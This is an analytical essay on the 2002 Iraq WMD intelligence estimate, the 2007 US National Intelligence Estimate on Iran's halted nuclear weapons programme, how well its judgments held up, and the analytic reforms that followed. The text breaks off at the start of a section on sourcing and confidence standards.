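# The 2007 Iran National Intelligence Estimate and Post-Iraq Analytic Reforms as Restraints on Preventive Attack

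## Preventive attack and the Iraq intelligence failure

In December 2007 the United States government published the main conclusions of a secret National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iran's nuclear work. An NIE is the most authoritative written judgment that US intelligence agencies produce together. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. The estimate came out after press reports that Washington was weighing air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Five years earlier the same agencies had told the president and Congress in an NIE that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. Congress and the agencies then changed how analysts describe their sources, express doubt and record disagreement, and the 2007 estimate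 became the most prominent product of those reforms. The hope was that more honest intelligence would make a government less likely to attack on a false belief. The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 have since challenged that hope, which matters again for proposals that states should deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage.

A preventive attack uses force to stop a danger that may arise later, whereas a pre-emptive attack hits an enemy who is about to strike. Israel's air raids on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian divisions were massed in Sinai, are the textbook case of pre-emption, though historians still argue over how close an Egyptian attack was. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the textbook case of prevention. A state that pre-empts can point to things happening now, such as troops moving up to a border, but a state that attacks preventively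 has only a forecast of what the other side will be able to do, and will want to do, in some years' time.

Congress used the preventive argument when it authorised the Iraq war in October 2002. In a clause of the law quoted by *Intelligence Estimates*, a Congressional Research Service study (Best, 2007), members cited Iraq's "demonstrated capability and willingness" to use weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and the risk that Baghdad would use them in a surprise attack or pass them to terrorists, but did not claim that an attack was imminent.

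Analysts need different evidence to judge what a state could do with the equipment, materials and people it has (its capability) and what its leaders have decided to do with them (their willingness, or intention). Satellites and shipping records can reveal a good deal about capability, but very few people may know what the leaders intend. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to explain the Iraq failure. According to its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), even some of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers did not know that he had halted nuclear work and destroyed his chemical and biological stocks.

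Dual-use goods could serve a weapons programme but also have ordinary military or civilian uses, so a purchase is evidence of capability but leaves intention open. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), members credited analysts with good work on how Iraq's purchases could help a weapons effort. But the analysts then judged that most of the purchases were meant for one, reasoning that Iraq would not need front companies to buy innocent goods. In fact, Iraq bought plainly innocent goods through front companies too, because United Nations officials often refused dual-use items under the sanctions, the legal route was slow, and hidden deals left more room for graft. The secrecy was therefore nearly useless for judging whether a purchase was meant for a weapons programme.

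### How an estimate is made

The formal process for producing an NIE dates from the 1950s. The executive branch, members of Congress or a military commander can request one when they want one answer from all the agencies to a question like this. An officer of the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which leads the writing of estimates, then prepares terms of reference, an outline of the questions the estimate must answer. Treverton (2013) explains in *CIA Support to Policymakers* that the drafter is often an analyst on loan from another agency, most often the CIA. Each agency reviews the draft on its own, and then their representatives go through it together line by line, sometimes for days.

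An agency that fails to persuade the others can write a dissenting footnote. Outside experts usually read the agreed text, and the drafters include a summary of their views. Last, the heads of the agencies meet to approve the estimate, typically on the day they receive it. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for estimates from 1952 to 1967, insisted that the finished text belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, the official who then led all the agencies. The agency heads could disagree with him in a footnote, but they could not outvote him. (The Director of National Intelligence, a post that Congress created in 2004, has since taken over that role.)

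The NIC's vice chairman told Senate staff that an estimate typically takes three to six months and that 60 days would be very fast. During the 1956 Suez crisis, officials drafted one in about half an hour, but it addressed only the narrow question of what Moscow intended after sending Britain and France a threatening note.

Estimates traditionally exclude detailed American plans, as Best notes. This matters a good deal for decisions about war, because readers learn what the agencies think about the danger but not whether bombing would remove it.

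### The 2002 estimate and the white paper

The Bush administration spent 2002 building support at home and abroad for action against Iraq, and by the autumn it was basing most of its case on WMD (Colby and Baker 2014, *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). Yet the intelligence agencies had never written an NIE devoted to Iraq's WMD programmes. Senators pressed for one. Richard Durbin wrote to the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, on 9 September, and three colleagues sent letters over the next eight days. When another senator, Richard Lugar, said at a hearing that the president did not have such an estimate, Tenet answered that he saw the president six mornings a week.

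Work on the estimate began by 12 September. The drafters copied language from existing papers, circulated a draft on the 23rd, held one all-day meeting with agency analysts on the 25th and sent out a second draft on the 26th. The agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October and the NIC printed it that day, less than three weeks after work began. The NIC skipped the peer review and the outside panel. Its vice chairman later said that outsiders would have been "an amen chorus", which may well be true but is a weak defence of skipping those reviews.

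Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and, if left alone, would probably have a weapon within the decade. According to the estimate, all the main parts of Iraq's biological weapons programme were active, most were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq had mobile facilities for producing the agents. The estimate also stated that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas, sarin and VX, held between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents, was developing small drones, probably to deliver biological weapons, and had missiles that exceeded the range the United Nations allowed. American investigators who searched the country after the invasion confirmed part of the missile claim and almost none of the others.

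Some of the overstatement was a matter of wording. The key judgments, the opening summary that is all many readers read, stated without qualification that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the statement should have begun with "we assess that," and the body of the text did include similar caveats. Several analysts blamed such errors on the rush, but most of them also said that more time would not have changed their main conclusions. The committee agreed that haste had not caused the fundamental flaws.

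In October the White House released a still cruder version to the public, an unclassified white paper that the CIA had prepared from the estimate. Best quotes its opening claim that Iraq, left unchecked, "will probably have a nuclear weapon during this decade". In the classified estimate, "most agencies" held this view with "moderate confidence". The passage Best quotes omits both qualifications and gives no sign that any agency disagreed. The Air Force had also objected, in a footnote to the classified text, that drones could possibly be used to deliver biological weapons but that other missions were more likely. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the white paper's key judgment on biological delivery implied a threat to the American homeland that was inconsistent with the classified estimate. The white paper became a central argument in the congressional debate, and according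 to Treverton the administration aimed it especially at reluctant Democrats.

### Curveball

Almost all of the agencies' information on the mobile biological facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, to whom they never had direct access. According to the WMD Commission, the Defense Department service that collected his reports did not try to establish whether he was reliable. Warning signs reached analysts well before October 2002, but most concerned unstable behaviour rather than lying, and the analysts discounted them. Curveball's account also matched what they already expected, which was that Iraq would move its biological production onto vehicles.

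The estimate based its much broader claim about the whole biological programme mainly on the mobile facilities. The claim therefore depended largely on one witness, whose account had not been checked and turned out to be made up.

Doubts about Curveball grew inside the agencies after October. Intelligence leaders did not tell Secretary of State Colin Powell about them, even though he was trying to remove questionable material in the weeks before his speech to the United Nations in February 2003. The Defense Intelligence Agency had officially discredited another informant as a fabricator almost a year before Powell spoke. His information still went into both the estimate and the speech because no uniform rule required an agency to recall reports that had turned out to be false. The commissioners also noticed that a series of items on the same subject in the president's daily intelligence briefing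 gives an impression of confirmation, even when every item comes from the same person.

### What the two inquiries found

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. It described a fault it called "layering", in which analysts build one judgment on another and lose the uncertainty along the way. In the clearest example, the chemical weapons claim, analysts took the presence of a certain tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From that they inferred that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, and from that they inferred renewed production and a stockpile of up to 500 tons. Readers of the estimate could not see this chain of inferences. If each of the three steps had a 70 per cent chance of being right given the step before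 (an invented figure), the chance that the whole chain was right would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent.

The committee also found what it called group think. Human-intelligence collectors were told to find out where Iraq's WMD were and how many it had, but never whether it had any. Analysts and collectors assumed that informants who denied the programmes were lying or ignorant, and valued the ones who confirmed them. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no weapons work at a vaccine institute named in the estimate, analysts attributed this to inexperienced inspectors and skilled Iraqi deception. Managers shared the presumption that Iraq had WMD and did not challenge it. When the drafters admitted uncertainty, they tended to suggest that Iraq was doing more than they knew, as in their warning that they were probably seeing only a portion of its efforts.

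The WMD Commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments. It put more weight than the senators did on the shortage of evidence, noting that after ten years of trying, the agencies had no good intelligence on the state of Iraq's programmes. Analysts instead drew inferences from Iraq's record. The commissioners thought this a reasonable place to start, since Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and hidden a nuclear programme whose discovery in 1991 came as a surprise. The analysts went wrong when they treated their hypothesis as settled and began, in effect, to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. When Iraq said that some aluminium tubes it had ordered were for rockets, they treated the explanation as a cover story. Because they took denial as well as confirmation as support for their theory, evidence could no longer test it. One of the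 estimate's main drafters told the commission he would still give it an "A", long after its findings had begun to prove wrong.

The commission conceded that an estimate openly based on Iraq's past conduct would have been far more defensible, but still wrong. Honest wording would have changed "Iraq has these weapons" to something like "Iraq probably kept some, and we have very little recent evidence", but it would not have led to the conclusion that Iraq had none.

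### Whether the intelligence decided anything

Both inquiries looked for political pressure on the analysts and reported no evidence that it had changed their judgments. But that finding rests heavily on what analysts told investigators about themselves, and the WMD Commission conceded that they worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the shift between earlier assessments and the 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. More important, neither inquiry had examined what policymakers did with the intelligence. The White House had given the commission no authority to do so, and the senators had put off part of that subject to a second phase. When they finished it in June 2008, they concluded that the intelligence of the time did not support several of the administration's specific claims about Iraqi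 WMD, as Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, so officials had gone beyond even a badly inflated estimate.

In *From Mandate to Results* (2024), Thomas Fingar argues that blaming the analysts was partly "a convenient way to redirect dissatisfaction with administration policy". He quotes the Washington saying that there are only two possibilities, policy success and intelligence failure. Fingar chaired the NIC from 2005 to 2008, had the job of restoring confidence in analysts, and oversaw the 2007 estimate on Iran, so he is hardly neutral, though he grants that criticism of the agencies was warranted. Other critics go further, and Colby and Baker summarise their views. Baker had been the commission's general counsel. These critics charge that the administration wanted the war for other reasons and used WMD as a convenient public rationale.

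The timing gives this charge some support. A government still undecided about Iraq's weapons would presumably have asked for its agencies' most authoritative judgment before campaigning on the subject, but the Senate had to ask for it. Estimates may not have had much influence in the White House anyway. A team of senior intelligence officials under Richard Kerr, whose 2004 review Best quotes, concluded that with few exceptions NIEs "have not carried great weight in policy deliberations", though customers often used them to promote their own agendas.

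The estimate was still relevant to Congress, which voted within weeks of it on a resolution that repeated the claims about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The resolution also cited Iraq's breaches of UN demands, support for terrorists and repression at home. A senator who was undecided in October 2002 might have voted differently after reading that the agencies had almost no recent evidence. For a president already set on war, the same statement would have affected only how he argued for it. The Iraq case cannot show how much the analysis influenced the president, because the analysis supported his policy throughout. Better analysis can restrain an attack only if the people deciding on it would change their decision in response.

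## What the 2007 Iran estimate said and whether it was right

The 2007 estimate on Iran is a better test than the Iraq case of whether analysis can restrain an attack, because its main finding undercut the policy of the president who received it. But the reforms deserve much credit only if the finding was true, since wrongly believing that a rival has stopped building a bomb is also a mistake, just as a false alarm is. The agencies made several claims in 2007, and some have held up much better than others.

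### The key judgments

The agencies gave a confidence level for nearly every claim in the released text, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007). Each level describes how good they thought their evidence and reasoning were, and they warned that even a high-confidence judgment could be wrong.

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iranian military bodies were working under government direction to develop nuclear weapons until autumn 2003 | High |
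| Iran then halted the programme, and the halt lasted at least several years | High |
| Iran did so mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of its undeclared nuclear work | High |
| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at a minimum keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |
| Iran did not have a nuclear weapon | Moderate to high |
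| Iran would probably become technically able to make enough bomb-grade uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015 | Moderate |
| Iran would probably make that uranium in secret plants rather than declared ones | Moderate |
| Iran could not make enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015 | High |
| Iran could eventually produce nuclear weapons if it decided to | High |

The Department of Energy, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and the NIC, which led the writing of the estimate, were less sure of its opening claim about the halt than most of the agencies that approved it. They agreed that the activities the agencies knew about had stopped, but because of gaps in the intelligence, they had only moderate confidence that this meant a halt to the entire programme.

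The State Department's intelligence bureau differed on timing, judging that technical and management problems made Iran unlikely to be able to make enough bomb-grade uranium before 2013. All the agencies accepted that Iran might not be able to do so until after 2015. They gave late 2009 as the earliest possible date but considered it very unlikely.

After its first clause, the estimate was fairly worrying. The agencies said they did not know whether Iran intended to develop nuclear weapons, or whether it had already set conditions for restarting the programme. They thought it would be hard to persuade Iran's leaders to give up the option for good. They wrote that only a political decision by those leaders would keep Iran from eventually building a bomb, and that such a decision could always be reversed.

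In May 2005 the same agencies had assessed, also with high confidence, that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons despite international pressure, though they did not consider it immovable. If the 2007 judgment is right, Iran had stopped its programme about a year and a half before that assessment. A country can be determined to have a bomb and still pause the work, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. The agencies nevertheless treated the change as a correction, and wrote that Iran seemed less determined than they had been judging since 2005. They used "high confidence" for two very different pictures of Iran within thirty months, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the phrase.

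In 2005 the agencies thought Iran was unlikely to have a weapon before the early or middle 2010s, although it might have enough material for one by the end of the 2000s if it worked faster than it had so far. The 2007 estimate gave nearly the same dates. The agencies had changed their minds about what Iran's leaders had decided, but their view of how soon Iran could have the material had barely changed.

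### What counted as a nuclear weapons programme

Much of the later quarrel was about a footnote to the first sentence. It defined "nuclear weapons program" as design and weaponization work and any covert uranium conversion and enrichment, but excluded "Iran's declared civil work related to uranium conversion and enrichment". The large centrifuge plant at Natanz therefore did not count as part of the weapons program, even though it was the main target of American diplomacy and of the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed in December 2006.

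This mattered because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power reactors or for bombs. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. To raise that share, a conversion plant turns the uranium into a gas, and centrifuges spin the gas to separate out the heavier atoms. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent.

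Most of the effort also comes early. In a thousand atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a plant has to remove some 825 of the other atoms, which leaves seven in 175. Reaching 90 per cent then means removing only about 167 more. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. A kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 193 of them if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 and the plant recycles the leftovers from the later stages. About 143 of these, or three-quarters, go into reaching 4 per cent. A country that has stockpiled reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment for a bomb, and has done it legally if it has declared the plant.

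Besides enriching uranium, a state that wants a bomb has to weaponize it. Engineers have to turn the enriched uranium into metal, shape it into a core, and surround it with explosives that detonate almost simultaneously and crush it. They also need a source of neutrons to start the chain reaction and a warhead that fits on a missile. This is skilled work, but *Understanding the NIE* (Squassoni 2007) reports that proliferation analysts generally assume a state can finish it within six months of obtaining the material.

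Critics therefore complained that the drafters had announced a halt to the easier half of building a bomb. Phillips (2008) collected their objections in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He quotes James Schlesinger, a former CIA director and secretary of defense and energy, who called the production of bomb material "the long pole in the tent". Natanz had about 3,000 centrifuges running at the time, and Iran planned to install 54,000. According to the Jerusalem Center's *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007), 3,000 could make enough uranium for at least one weapon a year.

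Some of this criticism is unfair. Phillips writes that the summary left out Iran's return to enrichment, but it is in the third key judgment, with the date (January 2006) and the comment that Iran had made significant progress in 2007. There was also a reason for the definition. Many countries enrich uranium for fuel, so a declared plant does not show what its owners want. A project to fit a nuclear warhead on a missile leaves very little doubt, so an agency that wants to know whether a government has decided to build a bomb will look for that first.

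Treverton makes the narrower and better complaint that the key judgments never explain that the supply of bomb material, rather than weapon design, would determine how soon Iran could build a bomb. Fingar himself planned to tell reporters that enrichment was the "pacing element". A specialist would know this, but a senator or a newspaper reader might not.

This doesn't make the claim about the halt false, but it does mean that the claim covered less than it seemed to and was of limited use to anyone worried about capability, as Israeli planners were. The Jerusalem Center describes their method as worst-case analysis, which treats Iran as a nuclear weapons state, for practical purposes, once it can make enough material, because foreigners can only guess at its intentions.

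The estimate's forecast of when Iran could produce enough bomb-grade uranium for a weapon turned out to be fairly accurate. By November 2011 Iran could enrich uranium to 20 per cent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA 2011), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations. In April 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry told senators that Iran would need about two months to produce enough bomb-grade uranium for a weapon. That fits the 2010–2015 window in the estimate's third key judgment.

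### How the agencies changed their minds

Work on the estimate began in late 2006. The NIC wanted to update an assessment that rested partly on information several years old, while Iran continued to enrich uranium. Members of Congress, some of whom feared that the administration was preparing for war, then used the defence authorisation law for 2007 to require a comprehensive estimate on Iran. The NIC agreed to write three estimates instead of one huge one.

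Unlike the Iraq estimate, the 2007 estimate stated at the start that it did not assume Iran wanted nuclear weapons. It examined both Iran's capability and its intent, "or lack thereof". By early June 2007, Fingar had a draft that needed only the agency heads' approval. Its judgments were nevertheless essentially the same as those made in 2005, including that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons.

New intelligence had begun to arrive in the first half of the year, and the NIC stopped the process to evaluate it. According to Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran* (2007), the evidence behind the estimate had accumulated since 2004, from a set of Iranian drawings to, most recently, intercepted calls between military commanders. Phillips also cites reports that a defector from Iran's Revolutionary Guard had said all weapons work stopped four years earlier. Members of Congress waiting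 for the estimate disliked the delay, and Fingar and Vann Van Diepen, the officer leading the work, spent several weeks explaining it to them.

Iran might have planted the evidence. A British official quoted by Phillips suspected that it had, since the Iranians knew that foreigners were listening to their telephones and would "say anything to throw us off". The American team repeatedly checked the new material for deception. It compared the new reports with the old ones and reviewed the old assessments in light of them. It also wrote an annex of alternative hypotheses about what the information might mean for Iran's intentions and capabilities.

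Other checks had been added since the 2002 Iraq estimate. The heads of the main collecting agencies, including the CIA's clandestine service and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, each had to submit a formal assessment of the strengths, weaknesses and credibility of the sources behind the critical judgments. The clandestine service also made sure that the draft used no source that an agency had withdrawn or seriously questioned. Nobody had to do this for the Iraq estimate, so a known fabricator's reports stayed in it.

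The estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. Fingar had his own tradecraft staff review it independently. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, called Fingar and Van Diepen into his office for several afternoons and told them to prove its conclusions. The agency heads approved the text on 27 November 2007. They thought it mostly reconfirmed earlier estimates. The exception was the judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program, which they moved to the opening sentence because the new analytic rules required them to highlight a changed judgment. The president heard the findings the next day, and the White House released the key judgments on 3 December.

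The whole process took about a year, compared with less than three weeks for the estimate on Iraq. But the agencies changed their minds because of new information from spies and intercepted communications, more than because of careful procedure. In June, when Fingar's changes had been taking hold for well over a year and he was pleased with the results, the drafters were still about to repeat the 2005 judgment. The reforms do deserve some credit for how officials handled the new evidence. They stopped a nearly finished document to test unwelcome evidence that they could have dismissed as Iranian deception, whereas in 2002 analysts had treated almost every Iraqi denial as a lie.

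### Whether Iran stopped

The IAEA's 2011 report gives the fullest official account of the programme. By about 2000 Iran had gathered its weapons research into a project called the AMAD Plan, run by a military scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. One part was meant to supply uranium for a secret enrichment effort. Another dealt with explosives and fast detonators, and a third with fitting a new payload into the nose of the Shahab 3 missile. Most of the work took place in 2002 and 2003. In late 2003 senior officials issued a "halt order" and the work stopped rather abruptly. Staff stayed on to write up what they had achieved, and then Iran cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces so that little evidence of the work would remain.

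Four years later, after further interviews and site visits, the IAEA reached a similar conclusion in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). The agency assessed that Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating work on a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that its later activities were not part of a coordinated effort.

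The two reports are weaker confirmation than they may appear. The IAEA based its account of the halt order on information from member states, quite possibly the same intelligence that the Americans had used in 2007. Iran confirmed many names and organisations but denied that the AMAD Plan had ever existed. It also obstructed the inspectors. After they asked in 2012 for access to Parchin, a military complex where the agency suspected explosives tests, Iran demolished buildings, scraped the ground and refurbished the main hall. When the inspectors got in three years later, the large steel chamber they were looking for was not there.

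Better evidence came from Israel in 2018, when its agents took part of an Iranian archive from a warehouse near Tehran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced this on 30 April. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agents took some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, about a fifth of the archive by Israel's estimate. Israel invited these Harvard researchers to examine some of the material, and they found that Iran's government had ordered a halt to most of the programme in late 2003. The day after Netanyahu's announcement, the IAEA (2018) repeated its 2015 finding.

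The first half of the estimate's opening sentence, which said that Iran had halted its weapons programme, was right. The archive largely answers the suspicion that Iran faked the halt. Officials staging a fake halt for foreign eavesdroppers would hardly have recorded it in files they were hiding from foreigners. Israel chose which documents to release and had every reason to pick those that made Iran look worse, yet they still contained the order to stop. Even some of the estimate's loudest opponents accepted in 2007 that there had been a halt. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, said that Iran had apparently stopped its military programme "for a certain period of time". An Iranian exile group that wanted the regime gone said the main research centre was closed in August 2003.

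The archive also makes the programme before 2003 look more serious. In 2015 the IAEA's director told the agency's board that the work did not get beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. In a later journal version of their study, Arnold and colleagues conclude that senior officials had decided in the late 1990s to manufacture weapons and test one underground, and report that Iran had made more technical progress than outsiders had understood. These findings give some support to the suspicion in Phillips's paper that Iran could accept a freeze on its design work because it already had a usable design. The evidence does not quite show that, but a halt sets a country back less when its engineers have already solved many of their problems and recorded the solutions.

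Phillips also objected that the key judgments ignored Iran's missiles, which he thought made little sense without nuclear warheads. He was right that the missiles and the bomb were connected, since the AMAD engineers were working on a nuclear payload for one of the missiles. But the evidence of that work dates from 2002 and 2003, which fits a programme that Iran then stopped. By 2015 the IAEA had no new information about it.

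### Whether Iran stayed stopped

The agencies sensibly had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted its weapons program by mid-2007. They had positive evidence of the halt, apparently including the words of Iranian officers, but they believed it had continued mostly because they had not seen a restart. Critics asked how quickly the agencies would notice a restart when they had taken nearly four years to notice the halt, and Treverton confirms that the NIC was not sure it would detect one quickly.

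A hypothetical example shows how much the chance of detection matters. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent suspicion that Iran has resumed work, and believes the agencies would have caught a restart half the time. If they find no evidence of one, the suspicion should fall to about 18 per cent. If they would have caught a restart only one time in five, it should fall only to about 26 per cent. A few dozen people in a few laboratories can carry out weaponization work, so the lower detection rate may be closer to the truth.

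Some weapons-related work continued after 2003. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had made computer models of a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, though it called the modelling incomplete and fragmented. One member state had also told the agency of a four-year programme, begun around 2006, to test the design of a neutron source. Iran denied any such work, and the agency did not reach a firm conclusion on it. Fakhrizadeh went on to lead a successor organisation under the defence ministry. The agency found no credible signs of weapons-related work after 2009, but it had cautioned in 2011 that it understood Iran's activities after 2003 less well than those of earlier years.

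The estimate defined the programme to include "nuclear weapon design", and modelling a nuclear explosive device is design work by any ordinary reading. So some of the work it said had stopped was probably under way while it was being written. Its fourth key judgment partly covers this, since it expected that some of Iran's commercial and conventional military research would be of limited use for nuclear weapons. The reservation from the Energy Department and the NIC held up better, because a gap in the intelligence could hide a few scattered modelling projects. An attentive reader of that reservation would have been less surprised by the IAEA's findings than a reader of the opening sentence.

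Others read the same evidence far more harshly. A monograph published by FDD (2018), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, used documents from the archive to argue that weaponization efforts continued after 2003. The exile group said that Iran had moved equipment out of its main research centre and resumed work at several places in 2004. Whether this amounts to a continuing programme depends a good deal on how one defines a programme. A few teams that maintain old skills and run calculations are worrying, but they fall far short of the organised effort of 2002, which included plans for warheads and a test. The Harvard researchers leave Iran's plans after 2003 as an open question, which seems right given the documents available. The archive mostly covers 1999 to 2003, as the Belfer Center at Harvard notes, so it was unlikely to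 settle what happened later.

American officials repeated the main judgment for years. In January 2010 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Ronald Burgess, said that the bottom line still held but added "we don't know what we don't know". The Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress in 2012 that Iran was keeping its options open and that he did not know whether it would eventually decide to build a bomb. In March 2025 a later director, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was at its highest level and without precedent for a state that had no nuclear weapons.

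The claim that Iran did not restart an organised weapons programme has held up well, except for the design work of 2005 to 2009. The same agencies restated it for seventeen years, so the restatements are not independent confirmation. But the officials saw new intelligence every year and served presidents of both parties, some of whom would have welcomed a different answer. Treverton writes that new information up to 2012 tended to confirm the judgment.

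### Fordow and covert enrichment

The second half of the footnote, which attracted much less attention in 2007, defined covert enrichment as part of a weapons programme. In their sixth key judgment, the agencies wrote that a growing amount of intelligence pointed to past covert conversion and enrichment work. They judged that Iran had probably stopped this work along with the rest of the programme in 2003, and had probably not restarted it through at least mid-2007.

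On 25 September 2009 the United States and its allies revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. The US government's talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* (2009), described a small covert site that Iran had been building "for several years". The IAEA later wrote that Iran had declared the plant, like the earlier one at Natanz, only after the agency had learned of it from others.

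The plant's size suggested that it was meant for weapons. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. As the Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said in 2007 that Natanz needed 50,000 to make meaningful amounts of fuel for one or two power stations. A plant with 3,000 was far too small for that but large enough to enrich uranium for weapons. It would also need uranium gas, and inspectors were watching Iran's only declared conversion plant, so the Carnegie analysis raised the possibility of a hidden one. Nobody seems to have found one. In 2015 the IAEA reported no sign of a secret fuel cycle beyond the activities that Iran had belatedly declared.

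Whether Fordow refutes the estimate depends on when the work began. According to Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009), a sceptical news report, American officials claimed that construction had started before March 2007 but would not give details. Iranian officials said that it had started only in 2008. Both sides had a legal motive, because in March 2007 Iran had withdrawn from a rule that required it to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. The IAEA held that Iran could not drop the rule on its own, but a start before that date would have been a clear violation even on Iran's reading. In November 2009 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. By then Iran put the start in the second half of 2007.

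American officials maintained that Iran had been building the plant before March 2007, but also that the discovery did not "in and of itself" contradict the 2007 estimate, a phrase that appears in the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. These claims are hard to reconcile. If Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant in early 2007, it was doing covert "enrichment-related work", and by the footnote's own terms part of the weapons programme was going on. The drafters' term "enrichment-related" is broader than enrichment itself, so it arguably covers work on a half-built hall that had no centrifuges and could not yet enrich anything.

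This was the weakest part of the estimate, and the error is more serious than the one about computer models because a hidden enrichment plant directly affects how soon a country can have a bomb. But the agencies had said "probably" and had expressed only moderate confidence in the judgment as a whole. In the same paragraph, they also predicted that Iran would use secret plants rather than declared ones if it made bomb-grade uranium. That was a good forecast of the kind of site Iran was building, though they were probably wrong that Iran had not yet started.

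### Why Iran stopped

The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted the programme primarily because of "increasing international scrutiny and pressure" after outsiders exposed its undeclared nuclear work. A few lines later they wrote that it had "probably" done so for this reason. Analysts can be highly confident that something is probable, but the two statements could leave a reader unsure how certain the agencies were about Iran's reason.

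The sequence of events partly supports their explanation. Iranian exiles revealed the sites at Natanz and Arak in August 2002. In June 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to meet its obligations, and in September its board gave Iran until the end of October to correct this. In October Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept tougher inspections, and the halt order dates from about the same time.

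But American troops had taken Baghdad in April 2003. Treverton quotes Henry Kissinger, who asked whether it was unreasonable to think that Iran's rulers had drawn the obvious lesson from Saddam Hussein's fall. Phillips went further and argued that the threat of American force was the main reason for Iran's halt. There was little serious diplomatic pressure in 2003, he said, since the first UN sanctions were still three years away. He also pointed to Libya, whose leader reportedly admitted that he gave up his weapons programmes because he feared an American attack. The released text does not mention the invasion of Iraq as a possible reason for the halt.

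Later evidence has favoured the critics on this point. According to the IAEA's information in 2011, growing concern about the security situation in Iraq and neighbouring countries led to the halt order. FDD (2019) examined minutes of internal Iranian discussions from the archive and named three reasons for the decision: inspections that were exposing secret sites, European diplomacy, and fear of an American invasion after the fall of Baghdad. FDD had its own view of how to influence Tehran, but its account is easier to believe because two of the three reasons support the agencies' explanation and only one supports the critics'.

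Fear of invasion alone does not fully explain Iran's behavior. By 2006 the US army was stuck in Iraq, and Tehran had much less reason to expect an invasion. Iran restarted its declared enrichment that January and soon stopped applying the tougher inspection rules. If only fear of invasion had been holding back the weapons project, Iran should have restarted that too, but the IAEA found no coordinated effort to do so. Something else was evidently restraining Iran, perhaps the fear of getting caught again.

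So the agencies were probably right that outside pressure mattered and wrong to express high confidence in an explanation that left out the war in Iraq. Their claim that Iran's leaders weigh costs and benefits holds whatever mix of these motives led to the halt. They drew on that claim to suggest that more scrutiny and pressure, together with some chance for Iran to gain security and prestige in other ways, might persuade Tehran to extend the halt. This conclusion is less secure, because if the threat of force contributed to Iran's decision in 2003, an estimate that made an American attack less likely would also have weakened one of the pressures behind the halt. Phillips made this complaint within weeks of the estimate's release.

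## Rules for describing sources, probability and confidence

Analysts had a common written standard for describing evidence and doubt when they wrote the 2007 estimate, but not when they wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq. The standard was five months old when the agency heads approved the 2007 estimate. Congress had ordered it in December 2004, and much of it addresses a particular fault in the work on Iraq.

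### Section 1019 and ICD 203

The legal basis for these rules is section 1019 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, the law that also created the Director of National Intelligence. The section is codified as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. The director must make one person or office responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and independent of political considerations, draws on all available sources, and uses sound analytic methods, which the agencies call tradecraft. That person or office may oversee analysis in general but may not help produce the reports under review.

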